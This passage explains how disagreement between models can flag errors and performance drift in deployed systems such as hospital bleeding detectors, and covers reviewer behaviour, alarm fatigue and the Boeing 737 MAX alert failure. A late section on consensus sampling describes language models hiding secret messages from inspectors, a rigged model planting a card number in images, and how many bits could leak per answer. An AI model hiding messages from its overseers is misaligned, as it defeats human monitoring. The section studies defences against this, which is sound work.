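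Even when the check works, it gives only a rate and doesn't identify every claim both models got wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained another classifier on the models' internal activity to rank the claims both probes had accepted, with the most suspicious first. On a set of simple factual statements, reviewing the top 10% would have found 78% of the shared errors. Across the test sets, the ranking had an average AUC of 0.82 on data like its training data, but only about 0.65 on new kinds of data. A hospital would therefore have to label its own cases before relying on such a ranking. It would also need access to the models' internal activity, which commercial products rarely provide.

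## Using disagreement to notice that a model is getting worse

A disagreement warning prompts a radiologist to recheck one scan. A hospital can also track disagreement over weeks or months to check whether a model has become less accurate since its release. Suppose two bleeding detectors normally disagree on 10% of scans, but disagree on 20% after the hospital installs a new scanner. The increase is a reason to investigate the primary model, even if nobody knows which detector was right about any particular scan.

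### Harmful and harmless shifts

The direct way to notice a decline is to compare the model's outputs with the correct answers. In radiology, the radiologist's final report can substitute for the correct answer. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends comparing the model's outputs with that report where possible. Other models have no such substitute, and their correct answers may arrive late or never.

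Many monitoring methods detect only changes in the data the model receives. They tend to raise too many alarms because many of these distribution shifts are harmless. If a hospital starts treating more young patients, whose scans are easier to read, the inputs change but the model may become more accurate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful only if it makes the model's performance fall too far below its original level.

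*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) describes an alarm based on changes in the internal activity of a model that processes radio signals. The alarm went off for 59% of the data windows from an unfamiliar type of radio channel, although the model's error had hardly changed. It also missed a loss of accuracy caused by movement.

### How D3M works

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that tries to raise an alarm only when a shift in the data worsens the model's performance. It uses predictive multiplicity, which means that models can fit the same training data about equally well and still give different answers. Such models mostly agree on familiar cases. They disagree more on unfamiliar cases because the training data constrain them less there, so any one model's answer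 is less trustworthy.

Training thousands of separate models would be too expensive, so D3M takes a shortcut.

1. Train one network that can produce many variants of its own predictions. For each case, its last layer gives a bell curve of possible scores for each class instead of a single score. Averaging over these curves gives the main prediction, which people act on, and random draws from them give the variants.
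2. Take a batch of familiar cases that the network didn't see in training. Draw 5,000 variants, calculate the share of cases on which each one differs from the main prediction, and record only the largest share.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 batches, resampled from the same pool of familiar cases. The 1,000 records show how far the most dissenting variant departs when nothing has changed.
4. After release, do the same with a batch of new cases of the same size, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds a chosen quantile of the records.

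Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will die within two weeks, and tests it with only three variants on batches of 20 patients. On one familiar batch, the variants differ from the main prediction for one, three and two patients. The hospital records the largest disagreement, which is 3 out of 20, or 15%. It repeats this for 100 familiar batches.

| Largest number of differing predictions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
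|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar batches | 10 | 30 | 35 | 16 | 6 | 3 |

The 90% quantile is four, because 91 of the 100 batches have four or fewer. If the alarm requires at least five, it goes off for nine of the 100 familiar batches. In a new batch, the variants differ from the main prediction for two, seven and four patients. The largest number is seven, so the alarm goes off before anyone at the hospital knows which of the 20 patients will die.

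The practical version of D3M also raises an alarm when the result exactly equals the quantile. With batches this small, that would increase the false-alarm rate in this example from 9% to 25%.

The variants differ only in the last layer, so they are more alike than the description suggests, and most would agree with the main prediction almost everywhere. To get more disagreement, D3M draws each variant's answer at random according to the probabilities that variant assigns, so a variant that gives a patient a 30% chance of dying predicts death 30% of the time. This makes D3M's measure close to the model's average uncertainty over the batch.

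### What the theory guarantees

If new patients come from the same population as the familiar ones, the false-alarm rate should be close to the chosen level. A hospital that allows a 10% rate and checks one batch a week can expect about five false alarms a year. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) instead controls the average time until a false alarm. This is easier to plan around, but the method tests for any shift, harmful or not.

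The guarantees for changed populations are weaker. They apply to an idealized version of D3M that searches through every model with a low error rate on the original population, instead of drawing variants at random. They also assume that there are two classes and that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. The number of new cases needed to detect a shift is then roughly proportional to

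1 / (ξ − 2ε)²

Here ξ is the largest rise in disagreement between the deployed model and any of these other models, and ε is the deployed model's original error rate. If ε is 5%, a rise of 30 percentage points requires a quarter as many cases as a rise of 20 points. The formula gives no guarantee for rises below 10 points. If the deployed model is poorly trained, the other models may already disagree with it so much on familiar cases that a harmful shift goes unnoticed, however many new cases the hospital collects.

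A more basic problem is that these results define deterioration as a rise in disagreement, which isn't the same as a loss of accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues try to connect the two with a lemma, but its condition can't hold for any real shift. The total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, and the lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least twice an upper limit on that distance. Disagreement between two models is one such event, so its probability can't rise by more than the limit. If the limit is 10 percentage points, disagreement can rise by at most 10 points, but the lemma requires a rise of at least 20.

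If the correct rule is among the candidate models, any loss of accuracy produces extra disagreement, because the deployed model disagrees with the correct rule more often. But disagreement can also increase without a loss of accuracy, and only experiments can show how often D3M raises false alarms.

### Comparison with Detectron

D3M builds on Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan developed at the same university and described in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). Detectron trains new models to disagree with the deployed model on a new batch of cases while still giving the right answers on the original training data. This is easy if the new cases differ from the training data but hard if they resemble it, because disagreeing on them then also makes the new models get similar training cases wrong.

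Detectron trains up to five such models in turn, each concentrating on the cases that the earlier ones failed to contradict. The training gives more weight to one more correct answer on the original data than to contradicting the deployed model on the whole new batch. Detectron then compares the share of contradicted cases in the new batch with the shares in familiar batches. A second version compares the entropy of the models' averaged predictions instead.

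Both papers used three datasets on which models are known to become less accurate. The heart-disease models were trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. CIFAR contains small photographs, and a newer collection serves as the shifted data. Camelyon contains slides of lymph nodes from different hospitals. The table gives the share of shifted batches of 50 that set off an alarm.

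| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, share of contradicted cases | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Best of the other methods | 98% | 74% | 89% |

D3M does worse than this suggests. Its figures come from tests that allowed false alarms on 10% of familiar batches, while the other methods were allowed only 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also left out Detectron's stronger entropy version. They kept only D3M runs with a false-alarm rate below 10%, and they chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected these same shifts, which a hospital can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

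D3M's results also varied a lot between runs. On the heart data, the standard deviation over ten runs was 33 percentage points, so a hospital that trained it once could get an alarm much better or worse than the average. Larger batches mostly solve this problem. With 200 cases per batch, D3M detected at least 99% of shifted batches in all three sets. At Esbjerg's volume, collecting 200 scans would take about three weeks.

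D3M's main advantage is that, unlike Detectron, it can check each batch without the original training data and without training new models. A hospital could therefore run it without storing another hospital's patient records. However, D3M requires the special last layer, so a hospital can't add it to a commercial detector that outputs only yes or no.

### The hospital test

The three standard tests contain only harmful shifts, so they can't show whether D3M avoids raising alarms during harmless ones. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used GEMINI, a research collection of Canadian hospital records. Their data covered more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with about 900 pieces of information on each patient. The model predicted death within 14 days, and D3M checked batches of 200 patients.

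In the first test, the model learned from patients admitted before 2018 and then made predictions for each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed. D3M raised few alarms, while three methods that measure the distance between old and new data raised many.

In the second test, the model learned only from patients aged 18 to 52. The researchers then mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was almost ten times as high (7.8% against 0.8%). The model became clearly less accurate, and D3M raised more alarms as the share of older patients grew. The other methods also detected this shift.

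These results are encouraging, but the harmless shift was mild and the harmful one was extreme. An alarm that responded only to the size of a shift could pass both tests. A better test would include a large harmless shift and a small harmful one.

Half-year periods can also hide short-lived problems. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a similar model using GEMINI records by comparing its outputs for different groups of patients. They found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

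### A harder test with fourteen shifts

CALD, a successor to D3M, works with models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which can make predictions from a new table of data without further training. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested CALD on seven harmful and seven harmless shifts. They counted a shift as harmless if accuracy rose or fell by less than about 4.8 percentage points.

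Like Detectron, CALD tries to make the model contradict its earlier predictions on a new batch while still getting a set of familiar cases right. It briefly retrains only the last part of the model, then measures the error on the familiar cases. If the new batch resembles them, the two goals conflict and the error stays high, so an unusually low error triggers a warning.

The table averages the published results over the seven shifts of each kind.

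| Method | Alarms on harmless shifts | Alarms on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| H-divergence, which compares old and new data | 91% | 89% |
| The model's confidence in its top answer | 55% | 95% |
| GradOrth, which uses the model's gradients | 36% | 76% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 53% | 77% |
| CALD with TabICL | 43% | 95% |

On one set of income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 older methods raised an alarm almost every time, while CALD stayed quiet. But CALD's overall advantage over a simple confidence score is modest, and an alarm on 43% of harmless batches would soon annoy hospital staff. Some of those alarms may be useful, because two of the shifts labeled harmless reduced accuracy by about 4.5 points.

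Nguyen and colleagues tuned one of CALD's settings separately for each shift, using data from that shift, but they report similar average detection with a fixed setting. They didn't compare CALD with D3M or Detectron, a comparison that would have required a different kind of model.

They also show mathematically why such an alarm can't separate harmful from harmless shifts perfectly. Accuracy falls only if more cases land where the model makes mistakes, and an alarm without correct answers can't identify where that is. Estimating the error directly can work better. In the study of radio signals, a monitor that did so raised an alarm in 82% of harmful windows and 9% of harmless ones. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a related method by Amoukou and colleagues, who train a second model to estimate the first one's errors.

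### What these alarms miss

The most serious gap is concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccines existed and would dangerously overestimate the risk after vaccination. If patients' scans and blood tests look the same as before, every variant of the model makes the same overestimate, and disagreement doesn't rise. New treatments can have the same effect. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that without correct answers, one can identify only shifts in the inputs.

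Disagreement can even fall when a model gets worse, as it did for the robot predictors on the slippery floor. D3M raises an alarm only when disagreement is unusually high, so it would miss such a decline. Investigating unusually low disagreement as well would be an easy improvement, though it would add some false alarms.

Slow drift is hard to detect because each batch looks almost normal. If disagreement rises from 10% to 12%, the change is about as large as the random variation in a single batch of 200. Over 16 batches, the same change is almost four times as large as the random variation in the average. A cumulative chart therefore adds up small excesses from batch to batch until the total passes a limit. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used such charts to follow how often chest X-ray programs reported each finding.

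The comparison period also matters, because a hospital that keeps updating its baseline from recent batches may gradually accept a worse model. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations that compares each run with two past periods to catch slow decay.

A model can get much worse for a small group of patients without much change in the overall disagreement rate. If a group makes up ten of the 200 patients in a batch, and disagreement within it jumps from 10% to 50%, that adds four disagreements and raises the overall rate by only two percentage points. *TRIAGE* warns that stable overall figures can hide drift in vulnerable groups. When the number of BNP tests (a blood test for heart failure) changed at one of the hospitals that Subasri and colleagues studied, the mortality model's AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A drop that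 large would make a good model nearly useless.

A hospital can monitor each group separately, but a group that makes up 5% of patients takes 20 times as long to fill a batch as all patients together. Monitoring more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeated looks at the data do. With ten independent groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 40%.

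### Tracking agreement at a hospital

Fang and colleagues suggest that hospitals could track daily, weekly or monthly agreement between the five checking networks and the commercial bleeding detector. A marked change might mean that patients, scanners or procedures have changed in a way that affects the detector. The researchers didn't test this further use of their monitor.

Their published counts show that the simplest version could fail. The table estimates what would happen if bleeds became more common but the models behaved the same on each kind of scan.

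| Scans with a bleed | All five networks agree with the detector | Detector reports a bleed | Detector is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54.3% | 6.5% | 5.6% |
| 15% | 54.5% | 12.1% | 9.2% |

The detector's error rate rises by about two-thirds, but full agreement hardly changes, because the networks agree with the detector about equally often on scans with and without a bleed. The share of scans the detector marks as bleeds nearly doubles, so a hospital should track that share too. It should also record agreement separately for "bleed" and "no bleed" outputs.

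The FAMOS study tracked agreement in a similar way, but between people and programs instead of between models. At two British hospital trusts, four readers each reviewed the outputs of chest X-ray programs in ten sessions over three months, in a simulation using past scans. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers suspect the readers there were becoming too trusting, so rising agreement with people is not necessarily a good sign.

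One advantage of comparing models with each other is that the models used as checks don't become more trusting with experience. But the comparison is only meaningful if those models stay the same. *MOSS* warns that a company may replace the model behind an online service without telling its customers. Agreement could then change suddenly even though the primary model, the patients and the scanners haven't changed.

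## What happens after a warning

A disagreement warning prevents harm only if the response is correct and timely. The tests on photographs and head scans assumed a reviewer who is always right. In practice, an operator has five main options, and each depends on something that may be missing when the warning comes.

| Response | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | Time, and a reviewer who does better on disputed cases than the primary model | Emergencies, and cases that experts also find hard |
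| Take the majority | A third model | Two models share an error and outvote the correct one |
| Choose the more cautious output | Agreement on which mistake is worse | Both mistakes do serious harm |
| Withhold the output | Someone who can decide without it | The gap itself misleads people or delays treatment |
| Switch to a simpler fallback | A safe state that the system can reach | No such state exists at that moment |

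For a bleeding detector, the cautious choice is to mark a scan as suspicious if any model reports a bleed. If 5% of patients had a bleed, this rule would catch most of the Stanford detector's misses, but it would also mark over 40% of scans as urgent, which is too many for the queue to be much help. Other decisions have no cautious option. For example, a car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind.

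Fallbacks have similar limits. A car can slow down and pull over if the road has a shoulder, but stopping in a tunnel or a fast lane creates a new danger. A hospital is better off because it can go back to reading scans in the order they arrive, provided it still has enough radiologists.

### Can a reviewer settle the dispute?

On a yes/no question, the primary model is right on every flagged case where the warning is false. Sending flagged cases to a reviewer therefore reduces errors only if

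reviewer's accuracy on flagged cases > 1 − precision of the warning

If a single dissenting network triggers a warning, the Stanford monitor's precision is 35%. The detector is then right on 65% of the flagged scans, so a reviewer must be right on more than 65% of them to improve on it. If the precision were 10%, the reviewer would have to be right more than 90% of the time, on cases that are probably harder than average.

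*Strengthening deep-learning models for intracranial hemorrhage detection* reports how accurately six experts re-read 161 hard head scans. Of these, 91 had been difficult for an AI program, and three earlier readers had disagreed on the other 70. The experts' accuracy ranged from 64% to 76%, and all six agreed on only 81 scans. A reviewer who was right on 70% of the Stanford monitor's 1,302 flagged scans would reduce the errors among them from 454 to about 390, while a perfect reviewer would remove them all.

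This comparison is too pessimistic, because the researchers chose the 161 scans for their difficulty. The reference answers were also unreliable. The experts changed 48 of them after discussion and a vote, so some of the answers counted as mistakes may have been correct. But a hospital has no better reference answer on the day of the scan, and few hospitals could gather six experts for each warning. Utah's reviewing physicians also disagreed about whether some renewals were appropriate.

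### How advice changes the reviewer's judgment

A reviewer who sees the models' outputs no longer judges independently. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, about 220 dermatologists each classified 24 cases, first alone and then with AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by 7, even though they had already committed to an answer. At those rates, advice has to be right more than 70% of the time to help on balance. A primary model may well be right less often than that when another model disagrees with it.

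Software suggestions can have a larger effect on accuracy. Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it didn't.

Showing a model's uncertainty might help people decide when to trust the model. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Thirty pharmacists checked photographs of pills against a reference image, each making 100 checks alone and 100 with AI advice. For half of the pharmacists, the advice included a chart of the model's probabilities. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

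| Situation | No AI | AI advice only | AI advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty display protects against bad advice to approve a wrong drug, but they have very little evidence for this. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% accuracy is the difference between 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. The display more clearly made pharmacists cautious. They caught more wrong drugs but also rejected more right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower than with plain advice (93.1% against 94.2%). The extra caution may still be worthwhile, because a wrong drug does more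 harm than a second check.

The last row matters most for disagreement warnings. False alarms persuaded some pharmacists to reject drugs they would probably have accepted on their own. Pharmacists also took longer to respond to false alarms, at 7.6 seconds with the uncertainty display and 9.3 without it, compared with about 5 seconds when the AI rightly approved a drug. The unaided block used different images, so the comparison with "no AI" is less exact than the comparison between the two kinds of advice.

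In other studies, AI support often saved time, but that doesn't necessarily mean it improved decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines faster (38.6 seconds instead of 45.2) and trusted them more when they saw where the model was uncertain. They rated quality by their own impression, so the results can't show whether the extra trust was justified. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI assistance cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. With it, inexperienced readers found every aneurysm, up from 69% without it, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, which could be due to chance.

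People may also pay less attention to cases without a flag. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI shortened readings, from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds, only when it found nothing. Nobody can tell from the times alone whether the readers missed more. In Fang and colleagues' data, the detector was wrong on 8.5% of the scans where all five checking networks agreed with it. Quicker readings would make these shared errors harder to catch.

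One remedy is to have reviewers judge the case before they see any AI output. Lester and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which veterinary radiologists who did so agreed less with the AI afterward, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore protects against bad advice, but it also leads reviewers to reject some good advice.

### When the system withholds its output

Hiding a doubtful output should prevent it from misleading anyone. Most evaluations of this approach assume that people then decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

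Each clinician treated nine simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. Each needs its own treatment, and a patient can have several at once. The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while the remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that might mislead them. The table covers only the conditions for which the predictions were potentially misleading.

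| | No AI | Misleading output shown | Misleading output withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the output eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones, which can be worse in respiratory failure. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians may also have focused on the conditions that still had a prediction.

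Withholding the misleading output instead of showing it raised accuracy from 50% to 55%, and the remaining gap to 62% was not statistically significant. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) therefore goes a little too far in concluding that deferral moves errors instead of removing them. But the experiment also favored withholding. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the system withheld every wrong prediction and few correct ones. No real system can do that, and *OmniMed-Jev* cites two studies that found medical models rarely abstain when it matters clinically.

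Experience with AI decision tools may reduce the problem. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the share of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the others. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the reason. A clearer message would be worth testing, such as one that names the condition and asks the clinician to assess it from the beginning.

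### The cost of frequent warnings

Suppose a hospital network runs 2,000 scans a day through its models, 10% of them trigger a warning, and each warning takes four minutes to review:

2,000 × 0.10 × 4 minutes = 800 minutes, or 13 hours and 20 minutes a day

Reviewing these warnings would keep two radiologists busy for most of a working day. If one warning in eight is correct, they spend 32 minutes on review for each error they find, which may be acceptable for missed bleeds but not for minor findings.

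The daily total also doesn't show how unevenly warnings may arrive. If half of them arrive within six hours, a single reviewer would have 400 minutes of work to do in 360 minutes, and would finish about 40 minutes late even without interruptions. A correct warning about a patient with a bleed may then be read too late, so the most urgent warnings need to be reviewed first.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore an alarm that is often false. It reduces the recall that counts in practice:

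effective recall = recall of the warning × share of correct warnings that people act on

If a strict threshold catches 50% of errors and staff act on 90% of correct warnings, the effective recall is 45%. A looser threshold that catches 80% of errors has an effective recall of only 40% if staff act on half of the correct warnings, so switching to it would add work and reduce protection.

These response rates are invented, and the experiments above were too short to provide real ones. Jabbour's clinicians saw nine patients and Lester's pharmacists worked for about an hour, but alarm fatigue can build up over months. Frequent false alarms at work seem likely to encourage it. Pettet and colleagues found no bleed in 69 of the 165 scans (42%) marked by the British teleradiology company's bleeding detector. In the Autopilot experiment, over 99% of warnings would be false if one moment in 1,000 were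 risky. An operator can at least log how often and how quickly staff dismiss warnings, and insert a few known errors to see whether anyone notices.

### Seconds to take over a car

A driver may have only a few seconds to respond to a warning, whereas a radiologist can spend four minutes on one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how people take back control from an automated car. It measures takeover time from the car's request until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. This time depends heavily on the setting. In one collection of 520 results, average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, while reports from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers gave a mean of 1.14 seconds.

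The slowest drivers matter more than the average. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* measured a mean of 3.98 seconds, but individual times ranged from 1.10 to 16.30 seconds. At 100 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 110 meters in 3.98 seconds and about 450 meters in 16.30 seconds.

Some cars give drivers far less time. In road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars signaled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. Almost nobody could respond that quickly, so the warning was useless as a safeguard.

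Warning drivers much earlier is only a partial solution. Liang and colleagues found that drivers may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm, and that very long lead times can reduce alertness. They propose predicting how long each driver will need to take over and adding a buffer. This requires reliably predicting the slowest responses, which are the hardest to predict, so a car also needs a fallback that works if the driver never responds.

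### The disagreement alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners have used disagreement alerts for many years. A Boeing 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of the nose that measures the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. An "AOA Disagree" message was supposed to appear on the pilots' displays when the two sensors differed by more than 10° for more than 10 seconds. The message had been standard on the previous generation of 737s since 2006.

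The message warning that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed could never appear on most MAX aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft traces this to a software repair in 2015. The message sometimes appeared when one sensor was giving no valid data, which made the comparison meaningless. The supplier's repair let the message appear only if the aircraft also had an angle-of-attack dial, an optional extra that more than 80% of the aircraft didn't have. Boeing tested the repair and accepted it without noticing this side effect.

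Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, decided it didn't affect safety, and postponed the correction until 2020. It told neither the airlines nor the US aviation regulator, and a manual it issued to Lion Air a year later still described a working alert. By October 2018, about 200 aircraft were flying without a working alert. Pilots could not tell, because a broken alert looks the same as a working one that hasn't been triggered. Operators of checking models face the same risk, and can reduce it by regularly feeding the system a case on which the models are known to disagree.

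The consequences were serious because of MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. MCAS relied on one sensor and didn't compare its reading with the other sensor's. On October 28, 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air aircraft with a left sensor that was wrong by 21°.

*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, describes the next flight, to Jakarta. Just after takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning of lost lift that continued for about 96 minutes. The alert for disagreement between the two sides' airspeed readings did work. The captain compared the two main displays, decided that his own was wrong, and gave control to the first officer. He then checked both displays against a standby instrument, which served as the sailors' third clock and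 confirmed that his display was wrong.

The aircraft then repeatedly pushed its nose down. The captain cut the power to the motor responsible, which also disabled MCAS. When he restored it a few minutes later, the nose-down movement resumed almost at once, so he cut it again and the crew adjusted the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. This simpler fallback worked. But none of the checklists the crew used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, and they continued to Jakarta with 182 passengers on board.

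After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a third warning light. He didn't mention the switches he had used or the column's shaking, which he considered a result of the other problems. The aircraft took off again the next morning and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

The House Transportation Committee argues that a working alert could have pointed the first crew, and then the mechanics, to the faulty sensor. The case for the alert is strongest for the mechanics, who would have had time to act on it. Its value to the second crew is less certain, because they would have received one more message among many, and Boeing said the alert was never meant to prompt a specific action. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the pilots' manual, so a pilot who saw the message would not have known that a bad sensor could push the nose down.

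The alert's delay was another concern. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. An alert that waits 10 seconds would be too slow if a sensor failed while MCAS was active. On the Lion Air flights, the sensor was wrong from the start, so the alert would probably have appeared before MCAS activated.

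It would have been better for MCAS to stop acting when the sensors disagreed, because the pilots would not have had to diagnose anything. The first crew had shown that the aircraft could fly without MCAS. The Lion Air aircraft and the one that crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 both lacked a working alert. Boeing had delivered only one aircraft with the corrected software before regulators grounded the fleet.

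### Withholding answers by consensus

A reviewer cannot detect every failure. For example, a language model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking text or image, and mathematicians have proved that for some hiding methods, no practical inspection of the output can detect the message. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes comparing the probabilities that several models assign to an answer and withholding the answer if too few of the models could plausibly have produced it.

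The operator has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The procedure runs for at most *R* rounds.

1. Pick a model at random and let it generate an answer.
2. Calculate the probability with which each of the *k* models would have generated exactly that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest values divided by the average of all *k*.
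4. If it is rejected, start the next round. After *R* rejections, return nothing.

The table shows how this works with three models, two of them safe.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 4% | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| Answer rigged by model 3 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 30% | 0.1% |

The guarantee is that

probability of an unsafe answer ≤ *R* × average risk of the *s* safest models

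If the two safe models each give an unsafe answer once in a million times, the risk over ten rounds stays below ten in a million, however bad the third model is. Nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance, because the bound holds for any set of unsafe answers.

The price is that the system sometimes gives no answer. How often depends on the overlap between the safe models. To calculate it for two models, take the lower of their probabilities for each possible answer and add these up. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never give the same answer have an overlap of 0. With three models, two of them safe,

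probability of no answer ≤ (1 − overlap/2)^*R*

With an overlap of 0.2, this limit is 35% after 10 rounds and 1% after 44. But 44 rounds also raise the limit on risk to 44 in a million.

The bound on how often the system gives no answer holds only if a majority of the models are safe. Even then, two good models may phrase a long text so differently that their overlap is almost zero, and the system would hardly ever answer. The method suits short answers with few possible wordings much better. It also needs each model's probabilities, so it can't use a commercial detector that outputs only yes or no. It can't correct errors that the supposedly safe models share. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a fault planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

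One test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which was rigged to hide a made-up credit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a rigged image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and the share of prompts without an image fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because the two unrigged sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of rigged images could still be as high as 12%.

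Repeated use also weakens the protection, since each answer can leak up to log₂(*R* + 1) bits of a secret, where *R* is the number of rounds. With four rounds the limit is about 2.3 bits, so the 67-bit card number could in principle leak over about 29 answers.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a version meant to answer more often. After the last rejection, it returns one of the rejected candidates half the time. This makes the system more useful but loses the original guarantee. With one round and one rigged model out of three, it could return a rigged answer about one time in six.

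## Using staged release and model comparison together

A hospital that wants to replace its bleeding detector can use the old version to test the new one. The procedure combines a silent trial, a staged release and disagreement warnings.

1. Run the new model silently on every scan while radiologists keep using the old model's output.
2. Ask radiologists to re-read every scan on which the models disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. They judge each scan before seeing either output.
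3. If the reviews favor the new model by a margin that the hospital chose in advance, use its output for a small share of scans. Repeat the reviews before each wider stage.
4. Keep the old model running on every scan as a checking model and a fallback.

The reviews show which model is more accurate, and the live stages show how radiologists respond to the new model's output. Because both models run on every scan, a 1% stage gives as much evidence about accuracy as a full release.

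### Which model is right when they disagree

A high disagreement rate is not a reason to reject the new model, because even a perfect model would disagree with the old one on every scan the old one gets wrong. Suppose a hospital network runs both models on 10,000 scans, the models disagree on 600, and radiologists review those 600.

| Disputed scans | New model right | Old model right |
|---|---|---|
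| Bleed | 40 | 15 |
| No bleed | 360 | 185 |
| Total | 400 | 200 |

On a yes/no question, exactly one of the two models is right about each disputed scan. On all other scans, both are right or both are wrong, so those scans don't affect the comparison. The new model therefore makes 200 fewer errors. McNemar's test measures whether chance could explain such a difference:

*z* = (new model's wins − old model's wins) / √(number of disagreements) = 200 / √600 ≈ 8.2

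If the models were equally accurate, *z* would exceed 2 only about 2% of the time. Randomly assigning 5,000 scans to each model would give a *z* of only about 4.6 for the same difference in accuracy, and the network would need correct answers for all 10,000 scans instead of 600.

The network should also compare the models on bleeds separately. If the two numbers in the first row were swapped, the new model would still be right on more of the disputed scans, 375 to 225, but it would miss 25 more bleeds than the old one. A small hospital may have too few disputed bleeds to check this. At the same rates, three months at Esbjerg would produce about 51 disputed scans, and fewer than five would show a bleed.

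### Errors that both versions make

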